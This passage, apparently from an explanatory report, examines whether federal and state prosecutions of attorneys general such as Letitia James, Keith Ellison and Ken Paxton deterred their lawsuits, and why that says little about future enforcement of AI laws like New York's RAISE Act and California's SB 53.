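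Ellison also kept suing. In June 2026 he won a case against an executive order on elections that Trump had issued in March, after the subpoenas arrived (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit against second Trump executive order on elections*, 2026). In Texas, Ken Paxton sued Google and Meta while under indictment for securities fraud. State prosecutors brought those charges, which were unrelated to his lawsuits, so his case bears on whether an AG can keep working under indictment, not on whether retaliation succeeds.

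### How far one case can be taken

James's record shows that federal charges don't stop every AG from suing the administration, but not how much a more cautious AG would give up. James had built much of her reputation on opposing Trump, in a state where many voters wanted her to, so retreating would have hurt her politically more than it would hurt most AGs. An AG who had won narrowly and had no private money for lawyers might leave a case to another state, and the public would probably never find out.

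The link to AI is even weaker. None of these criminal inquiries arose from a case against an AI company, and James could not have enforced the RAISE Act during any of them because it had not taken effect. If she brings no cases under it in 2027, that will be poor evidence that the prosecution deterred her, because California's attorney general, whom federal prosecutors had not charged, also brought no public case in SB 53's first eleven months.
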